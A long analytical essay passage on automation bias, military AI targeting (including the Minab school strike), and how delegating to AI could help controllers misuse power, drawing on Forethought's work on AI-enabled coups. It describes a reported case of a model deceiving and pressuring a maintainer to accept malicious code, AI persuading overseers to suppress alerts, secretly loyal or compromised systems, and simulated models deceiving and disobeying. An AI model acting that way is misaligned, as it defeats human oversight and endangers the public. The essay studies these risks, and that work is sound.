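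A machine that refused to fire at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the airliner, although an attacker who learned of this rule could climb and transmit a civilian code too. The Vincennes crew had better information on their screens than the Patriot crew had, and a few minutes to read it, but they failed to interpret it correctly during a battle.

Agreement between sources can also mislead a competent officer, because if everyone already expects the enemy to appear, further reports can add little to the first. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

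Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine decide. He argues that a soldier has to infer whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and that AI cannot supply that judgement. He may be right, but his own mistake is better evidence for getting a second opinion than for the claim that people judge well under fire.

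### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article's account of the causes comes from unnamed officials describing an unreleased Pentagon investigation. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. What follows about the investigation is therefore provisional.

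The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Just Security, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the targeting data, still listed the building as part of the base.

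At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database behind the target lists, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. In his letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns.

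The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. Before this attack, much of that work took several minutes in the Maven Smart System, officials told the Los Angeles Times. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders plan strikes. The school was entered in Maven with the wrong classification, and the system's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

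People still reviewed the target afterwards, and they were confident that it was military. Suppose five reviewers each miss one error in five. If they work from independent evidence, all five will miss the same error about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But they are likely to miss it together if they all rely on the same outdated record. The outdated record was a common-cause failure, so a sixth reviewer using it would hardly have helped.

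Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users often develop working assumptions that differ from a contract. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. If this is right, the check the staff expected was feasible, but nobody had built it before the strike.

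Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, another possible check, from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases warned that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets. On this account, the commanders overruled a correct warning because they were in a hurry, rather than trusting a system too much when it gave no warning.

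Both accounts could be true. Someone can see a notice that a record is old and still not know that the building is now a school, and staff who expected Maven to find contradictions may not have known what their commanders had bypassed. The remedies differ, though, because better software would help staff who lack a warning but would not stop a commander from ignoring one.

In March, several former military officials blamed people for the deadly school strike in Iran, saying that analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed it. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that officials considered human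 error a likelier cause than new technology.

They have a strong case about the origin of the error, since the record was out of date long before Maven proposed the target. That does not settle whether the faster process made the error harder to catch. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but that without comparing new images with old ones they had little reason to doubt it. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, warned that reliance on machine output could short-circuit critical human review.

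Outsiders have a harder time establishing whether anyone felt free to refuse. Cohen reports that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims. An analyst who remembers this may hesitate to question a target list that the White House wants quickly, but no public evidence shows that this kind of hesitation occurred with Minab.

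### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show how approvers fail but not how often, because the disasters that approvers prevent seldom make the news. Experimenters can measure the failure rate by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation in about 65 per cent of cases, even though gauges that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

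Wrong automated suggestions mislead experts too, though less often than they mislead novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of the images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20.

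A 2025 trial suggests that training in AI does not fully prevent people from accepting its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken training that included how to evaluate such advice critically. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, and it does not show how the same doctors would have done without the training.

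The largest experiment on a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, saw a recommendation attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. A short introduction to AI could therefore make a sceptical officer too trusting. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment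 is better evidence of the pattern than of how often a trained crew would err.

A human check can make an accurate system less accurate. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. These averages don't settle the question for weapons or power grids, because a human approver who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the rare error that would kill hundreds.

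It also matters whether the human or the machine is better at the particular task. Military Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The same article describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was correct about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. An approver may treat that confidence figure as independent evidence, even though it comes from the system she is supposed to be checking.

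### Losing the skill to take over

A competent approver may lose skill over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task takes away the practice people need to do it well. Designers leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But failures tend to come in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual and now has less. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors lack that experience.

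Bainbridge added that people are poor at monitoring because they cannot stay alert for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the machine was installed because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator also has to judge, in real time, decisions that she could not have made herself.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits Bainbridge's argument. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly manually at high altitude, which they had little training to do. They put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

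Skill may fade faster than one would expect. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the drop.

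An officer who approves targets has to know what a sound target file looks like, even though she never takes over the controls as a pilot does. Staff who spent hours assembling target lists presumably learned where the records tend to be wrong. If Maven assembles the lists in minutes, the next generation of reviewers will get much less of that practice. Regular exercises in assembling lists by hand are one possible remedy.

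### When the machine can argue

Older systems of Maven's kind, such as Patriot, only displayed a classification, but a language model can also argue for its recommendation. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) examine the possibility that an AI system misleads or manipulates the people who oversee it. They point out that research on controlling AI often assumes that human overseers are scarce but reliable, even though a misaligned system could target them.

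Their main example is an incident from July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It submitted the code under one false identity, endorsed it under another, and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve it. When a user asked questions, it gave false reassurances. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed because people were vigilant, so the incident is evidence that human approval can stop a harmful action, as well as evidence that an AI system may try to manipulate the people whose approval it needs.

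Levy and colleagues explain that persuasion can cause a bad approval only if the human discusses the matter with the AI, the AI tries to persuade her, and the attempt succeeds. Success may be quite likely, since a 2026 experiment they cite found AI systems more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to win. But a dubious argument can also make the overseer more suspicious. Eight researchers they surveyed disagreed widely about which scenarios were the most dangerous. Those with low estimates tended to stress how hard it would be for an AI system to evade monitoring, while those with high estimates assumed that it had already done so.

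The paper names military decision support and critical infrastructure among the settings where such persuasion would be most dangerous, but all five of its detailed scenarios take place in AI companies. In one, an AI system persuades a security analyst to suppress important alerts. Similarly, an assistant on a power grid could convince an operator that a genuine alarm came from a broken sensor. She could check by phoning the substation, but only if she had time and still suspected that the alarm might be genuine.

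A system can make a one-sided case without hostile aims. According to Military Times, the Claude model inside Maven ranks targets and also drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer reading the draft therefore gets the target and the argument for it from the same system. Even a careful and honest draft based on the military's record of Minab would have justified an attack on a naval base.

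## How could delegation help a human controller misuse power?

People in a chain of command can stop a superior's abuse of power as well as a machine's mistake. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to overturn his decree. Some commanders refused orders, and the lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, which researches the consequences of very advanced AI, says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, also credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If Yoon had instead sent armed robots that simply followed instructions,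 they would not have refused or held back.

### The argument in five steps

The argument that delegation helps a controller (the person or organisation in charge of a system) misuse power has five steps:

1. The automated system can cause an action without a further human decision.
2. A controller determines what it does through its instructions, data, settings or updates.
3. The controller no longer needs the subordinates who might have refused or reported an unlawful order.
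4. Everyone expects the system to make errors, so a deliberate harm can pass for one.
5. The controller can therefore do more harm than before without anyone stopping or discovering it.

Steps 1 and 2 are true of almost any automated system, including a protective relay. The argument's strength depends on step 3, and the number of people removed from the process varies widely between systems. A relay replaced nobody who could have refused, because no operator is fast enough to do its job, and it cannot distinguish a government's supporters from its opponents. A system that chooses which districts lose power, or which person a drone follows, takes over work that subordinates could once refuse to do.

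Only step 4 depends on the system making errors. A perfectly reliable grid system would do exactly what its controller instructed, so the controller would still need no accomplices and could also count on the plan working. But if one region lost power while the network was healthy, somebody must have ordered it, and there would be few suspects. With an unreliable system, people will suspect a malfunction first, though experiments on blame are needed to show how far they accept that excuse from the person in charge.

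Better engineering would therefore make it somewhat harder for the controller to pass off misuse as a malfunction, but neither that nor better alignment would bring back the people who could refuse orders. Forethought points out that even a perfectly aligned AI system is catastrophic if it is loyal to someone staging a coup.

Replacing subordinates with an automated system also makes a controller's cover story more effective, because subordinates who help can later reveal what happened. At the Las Vegas plant that Enron shut down in 2001, the staff knew that maintenance was a pretext, and a recording of the Enron trader's call came out years later. An automated plant would have had no staff to contradict the trader.

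### What refusal achieves

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that human operators limit traditional weapons because a person can control only one drone, makes decisions at human speed and may refuse unethical orders. A refusal can constrain a leader even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned and his deputy also refused, so the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals turned the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

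A few people who refuse or obey can decide whether a military coup succeeds. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers side with the plotters and the coup succeeds.

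A minority can win a coup even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because each soldier can see only that nobody is defending it. According to cases Davidson cites elsewhere, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

Davidson thinks a coup in a country with a partly automated army could succeed if 10 per cent of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Designers often make machines stop when a situation is unclear. This is a sensible way to keep a factory safe, but a defending force that stopped during a coup could let the plotters succeed.

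A new regime also depends on people after it has seized power. In another of Davidson's Ghanaian examples, the military handed power back because widespread discontent left it unable to run the country. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of civil servants, engineers and police who refused to cooperate.

### Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies or projects that build the most advanced AI. They identify three risk factors.

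One is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, which could come about without any plot. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be completely legal to program such robots to follow the president's instructions.

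A controller could also misuse power through secret loyalty, a system's hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. If the chief executive of an AI company had replaced its researchers with AI systems that obeyed him, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and armed forces might eventually buy systems descended from them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish secret loyalty from a backdoor, which produces a few chosen behaviours in response to rare inputs, because a secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly in situations he hadn't foreseen. They conceded in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to make a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing. Whether tests could detect such loyalty is a separate and large question.

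The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, doesn't require any AI in the military. A few people might have AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months.

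The risk factors also strengthen one another. A general who plans a coup today has to find out which officers would join him, and each conversation could expose him. If he had private access to copies of the AI systems that the army uses, he could repeatedly test which orders they would follow without any of them reporting him.

#### The military pathway

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to gain control of enough automated force for a coup:

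- A leader orders a coup through a command structure that gives too much weight to his orders.
- Somebody outside the chain of command uses systems that are secretly loyal to him.
- A group with superior hacking ability takes over some of the military's systems and disables others. This is easier if the systems share software and therefore have the same weaknesses.
- A leader or company secretly builds a new force in automated factories, where there are no workers who might report it.

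A leader who abuses a command structure is misusing the systems in the strict sense, because the leader has legitimate power over them. Hacking and hidden loyalties are cases of compromise. Of the four, only the secret factories don't require the state to have already deployed autonomous forces.

#### How much capability the analysis assumes

Davidson and colleagues' analysis assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They described this as far beyond the AI of early 2025, but thought it plausible within five or ten years. They also assume enormous numbers of AI workers. They expect the largest AI company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so a company whose AI was as efficient as a brain could run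 between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

They do not assume that one company has a monopoly, that the country is a democracy, or that researchers have solved alignment, although several of these conditions would change the level of risk. Davidson told AXRP that he put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a chance of roughly 40 per cent, then wondered whether he should go higher because a coup could come from either a company or the government. The number is useful mainly as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

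Armed forces are moving in the direction the analysis assumes, but their known uses of AI are much more limited. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to help plan operations. It predicts that the next step will be AI agents that take actions, in work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Competition also seems to be speeding up deployment, as Davidson and colleagues predicted. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the 2025 American national security strategy includes a vow to dominate autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it in January 2026 with a memo on accelerating military AI.

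The five-step argument also applies to much less capable systems. A simple program that can disconnect customers can replace the people who would otherwise have to do it, so someone who doubts that robots will soon replace soldiers still has reason to worry about smaller abuses.

#### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to put rules against assisting coups in government contracts and in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. They also want developers to test models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering by the company's own executives, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, forbid its use for partisan ends, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing control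 in this way also helps keep a human override working.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to abolish these safeguards first. The report acknowledges this but argues that neither side alone can remove some of them, such as terms of service that software enforces. Forethought's later article, however, argues that companies are poorly placed to police how governments use their models, because contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of use. It adds that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

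### A power cut during a disputed election

Suppose a presidential election ends in a near tie, and a court orders a new vote in one region where the challenger is strong. An official appointed by the sitting president has lawful access to the automated controller that runs the national grid. On the day of the vote, he uses it to cut power to the region. Polling stations close, many people never get to vote, and the official blames a malfunction.

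In a grid run by people, he would need far more help:

| What the plot needs | Grid run by people | Automated grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the cut | The official and a control-room manager | The official |
| Carrying it out | National and regional operators, who can see that there is no shortage | Nobody, or one technician |
| Keeping the power off | Staff who would normally restore it | Nobody, unless crews can restore it by hand |
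| Explaining it | Engineers who agree to lie | A spokesperson who may believe the excuse |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plot needs twelve willing helpers when people run the grid and two when it is automated. If each helper independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the official, the chance that all twelve cooperate is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. With two helpers it is 0.8², or 64 per cent. If the plot needs no helpers, nobody inside the organisation is left to stop him. The chance of success falls quickly as the number of necessary helpers grows, even when most people are obedient.

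Automation still leaves some people who could interfere. If local crews can reconnect the region by hand, the official has to persuade them not to, and they can again refuse. Some of the people who remain may help him without knowing it. An engineer who sincerely believes there was a software fault has no reason to refuse to report it, and is more convincing than one who is lying.

The official can then blame the blackout on the system's poor reliability. Suppose that before the vote, a fair-minded observer put the chance that the official would deliberately cause a blackout at 1 per cent. If the controller wrongly blacks out the region about once a month, the chance of an accidental blackout on that day is 12 in 365, or about 3 per cent. Leaving aside storms and foreign attacks, the blackout is then about three times as likely to be an accident as a plot. If the controller makes this error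 only once a century, the chance of an accident on that day is about 1 in 36,500, and the observer can be more than 99 per cent sure that the blackout was deliberate.

The excuse becomes less believable each time the official uses it, though the official may need only one blackout. If half of the country's regions favour the challenger, the chance that five accidental blackouts all hit those regions is 1 in 32, and journalists would notice.

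Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers. He needs a plausible enemy and evidence pointing to it, whereas blaming a malfunction would require only a system that people already distrust.

### Would a plotter trust an unreliable machine?

An unreliable system is a poor tool for misusing power, since it could cut off the wrong region or act a day early. AI models might also disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models deceived people without being told to and disobeyed their supervisor by launching nuclear strikes. A general who has watched such a test should hesitate to rely on the model if its failure could get him killed.

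A system can be unreliable in general and still reliably do what an official needs to misuse power. A grid controller that misjudges storms and heatwaves will probably still disconnect a region when instructed to, because following a direct command is much easier than diagnosing a fault. The errors that give the official an excuse can be in a different part of the system from the function that does the harm. A failed attempt may also carry little risk for the official, because a blackout in the wrong region looks like another malfunction.

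The objection is much stronger for a coup, where many systems have to work at once and failure may mean prison or death. Obvious unreliability probably deters such plots, but it would not deter a plotter who wrongly believes that his AI systems are loyal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone might attempt a coup with AI that is only pretending to serve him. He might succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power themselves.

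### Who can read the records

Computers can log every command, which makes an order to a computer harder to deny than a minister's private hint to an official. Forethought accepts that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. On this view, automation should make misuse riskier for the controller.

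A log would expose misuse if somebody independent could read it, but the controller's own organisation often keeps the records. In the election example, the official might decide whether investigators see the log. Military and intelligence records are usually secret, and under zero data retention the AI company has no copy. The log may also record that someone changed a setting but not why, and an official who alters the data the system relies on may never give it an improper command for the log to record.

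Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a 2023 American declaration that calls on states to make the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI transparent and auditable. That information would help an investigator find out how a system was built, but not what orders it received. Forethought proposes that the United States log government use of AI comprehensively, treat the logs as federal records, and automatically alert courts or congressional committees to suspicious behaviour. Under such rules, the records could be a better check on misuse than human memory.

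Even good records of who gave an order usually help only after the harm is done. A human operator can keep polling stations open by refusing an order that would close them. If an automated system carries out the order instead, an investigator may find it six months later, when the president who benefited has already taken office. The prospect of being found out can still deter an official, but less so if winning would put him in charge of the investigation.

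### People obey unlawful orders too

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. In an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. Critics have questioned whether all the participants believed the shocks were real, and people may behave differently in an army than in a laboratory, but the result gives no reason to conclude that most people refuse.

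The safeguard can work even if most people would obey. If 65 per cent of people obey, as in Milgram's experiment, the chance that twelve independent people all do so is about 0.6 per cent. Real colleagues are not independent, since they watch one another, and this can make refusal more or less likely. In a later version of the experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 real participants went on to the maximum shock. One refusal can thus lead to others, provided other people are present.

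Another version of Milgram's obedience experiment suggests that automation could also make the remaining staff less likely to refuse orders. When someone else pressed the switch that delivered the shocks and the participant had only a secondary task, 37 of 40 participants stayed until the end. An operator who only confirms that an automated system is running normally is in a similar position, and may feel less responsible for what it does than one who opens the breaker herself.

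How much protection delegation removes also depends on the country. A dictator whose soldiers obey every order gains little from replacing them, at least at first. Coups are rare in mature democracies, and Davidson attributes this partly to soldiers who are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. He told the AXRP podcast that an American president would find it very hard to get the military's active help with a coup. Automating those soldiers' work would remove a check that has worked well.

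Keeping a human in charge does not necessarily preserve the check that subordinates provide when they can refuse orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Such a chain helps a court identify whom to hold accountable. But if it consists of one commander and a thousand drones, nobody below the commander can refuse an order.

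### Should an AI system refuse unlawful orders?

Developers could try to build military AI that refuses unlawful orders. Such a system might be a better check than a frightened subordinate, because it has no career or family to threaten. If this worked, every copy would refuse, so a plotter could not look for the few that would obey. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal. They acknowledge that this would break with current practice, in which military AI follows instructions and human operators are responsible for staying within the law.

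Somebody then has to decide what counts as lawful. In the election example, the official might tell the system that an emergency decree authorises the power cut. A human operator could telephone a colleague, check the news, or become suspicious because the decree affects only the challenger's stronghold. An AI system often knows less about the situation and is easier to fool with false information. Davidson and colleagues add that a plotter with powerful AI advisers could search for a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously. An argument that convinced one copy of the system would probably convince the rest.

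They examine three ways of settling unclear cases and find dangers in all of them:

- The system could follow what the authors of its rules intended. This gives the authors too much power, since they might have intentions that no other reader could find in the text.
- It could defer to a court or committee. The committee could then stage the coup itself, whereas human soldiers would be unlikely to obey a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government. It would be safer, though vaguer, to have the system predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith.
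- It could interpret the text for itself. It might then accept a loophole that nobody had noticed.

Their main recommendation is to test systems and their rules beforehand against a huge number of unclear cases, including absurd ones. This would make surprises less common, but a plotter needs to find only one case that the testers missed.

A system that follows the law too faithfully could also do harm. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that American independence was illegal under British law, and that it is sometimes good for part of a state to be able to break away. Davidson agreed that a naive version of law-following AI might lock in too much. He added that a country that automates its army must decide in advance, at least implicitly, whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis. In a dictatorship, the law may require obedience to the dictator, so machines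 that follow it would help him rule.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon ultimatum over the use of its models, which made it a practical question who sets the limits. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, praised the company for holding to limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. But he argued that people's basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy, and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law. That would give the decision to people voters can remove. It would help less against a government that controls the legislature, which is a reason to have limits from more than one source.

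A refusal rule can be useful without settling every constitutional question. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that it is hard to assess when a command would do that. On a power grid, engineers could often write rules that require no legal judgement. The automated controller could disconnect customers within seconds when measurements show that the grid is failing, and refuse to cut off a whole region when there is no shortage or fault. Weapons have no comparable measurement for determining whether the people in front of them are rebels or lawmakers.

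Such a rule could still be wrong in an unforeseen emergency, such as a flood that makes it dangerous to leave the electricity on, so somebody needs the authority to change or suspend it. If the official in the election example has that authority, he can suspend the rule before he cuts off the region. The rule would stop him only if suspending it required the consent of someone who does not answer to him.

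## Can a controller blame the machine?

An official who blacks out a region during an election has to explain it afterwards. Saying that the system malfunctioned helps him only if voters, courts or foreign governments accept that explanation. Some of the best evidence on whether they would comes from civilian cases, because armed forces rarely let outsiders establish what went wrong. Scandals at a carmaker and a post office are useful here because both involved software that only its owners could easily inspect, and official bodies have since established much of the truth.

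### Volkswagen's technical problems

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with a "defeat device", according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). This software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of diesel cars on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

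American regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the emissions. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), prosecutors alleged that the company responded with data and presentations that made the emissions look like the result of innocent mechanical and technological problems. They also alleged that it then recalled cars in 2015, supposedly to fix those problems, but left the device in place. In March 2017, the US Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen had pleaded guilty to lying to regulators, concealing the cheating from them and destroying documents. The company also signed an agreed statement of facts. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the statement's account begins in 2006, when supervisors found that they could not design an engine that was both clean enough and attractive to American buyers.

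The excuse was believable because exhaust systems do break down, and a broken one pollutes more. But a repair should have fixed a malfunction, and when Californian officials tested recalled cars, the emissions were still far too high. The regulators also refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, 16 months after the researchers had published, Volkswagen admitted to the device.

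An army that falsely blamed a machine would be much harder to catch than a carmaker. A university can rent a diesel car and measure its exhaust, but it can't borrow a missile battery. Few regulators could keep a defence ministry's next weapon out of service until the ministry explained what the last one did.

### The Post Office and its branch operators

In the British Post Office scandal, the people who blamed the machine were telling the truth. From 1999, the Post Office made its branches use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Those who could not explain a shortfall risked prosecution for theft or false accounting.

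The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the original version of Horizon sometimes showed losses that did not exist. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have known it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them.

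In a later case at Dalmellington in Scotland, a subpostmaster pressed a key several times when the screen seemed to freeze during an £8,000 cash delivery. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000.

The High Court found in 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters, that Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. A shortfall could therefore come from theft, an operator's mistake, a software fault or a change made at Fujitsu, but the subpostmaster could see only the shortfall. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Fujitsu held the detailed records that could have provided this evidence.

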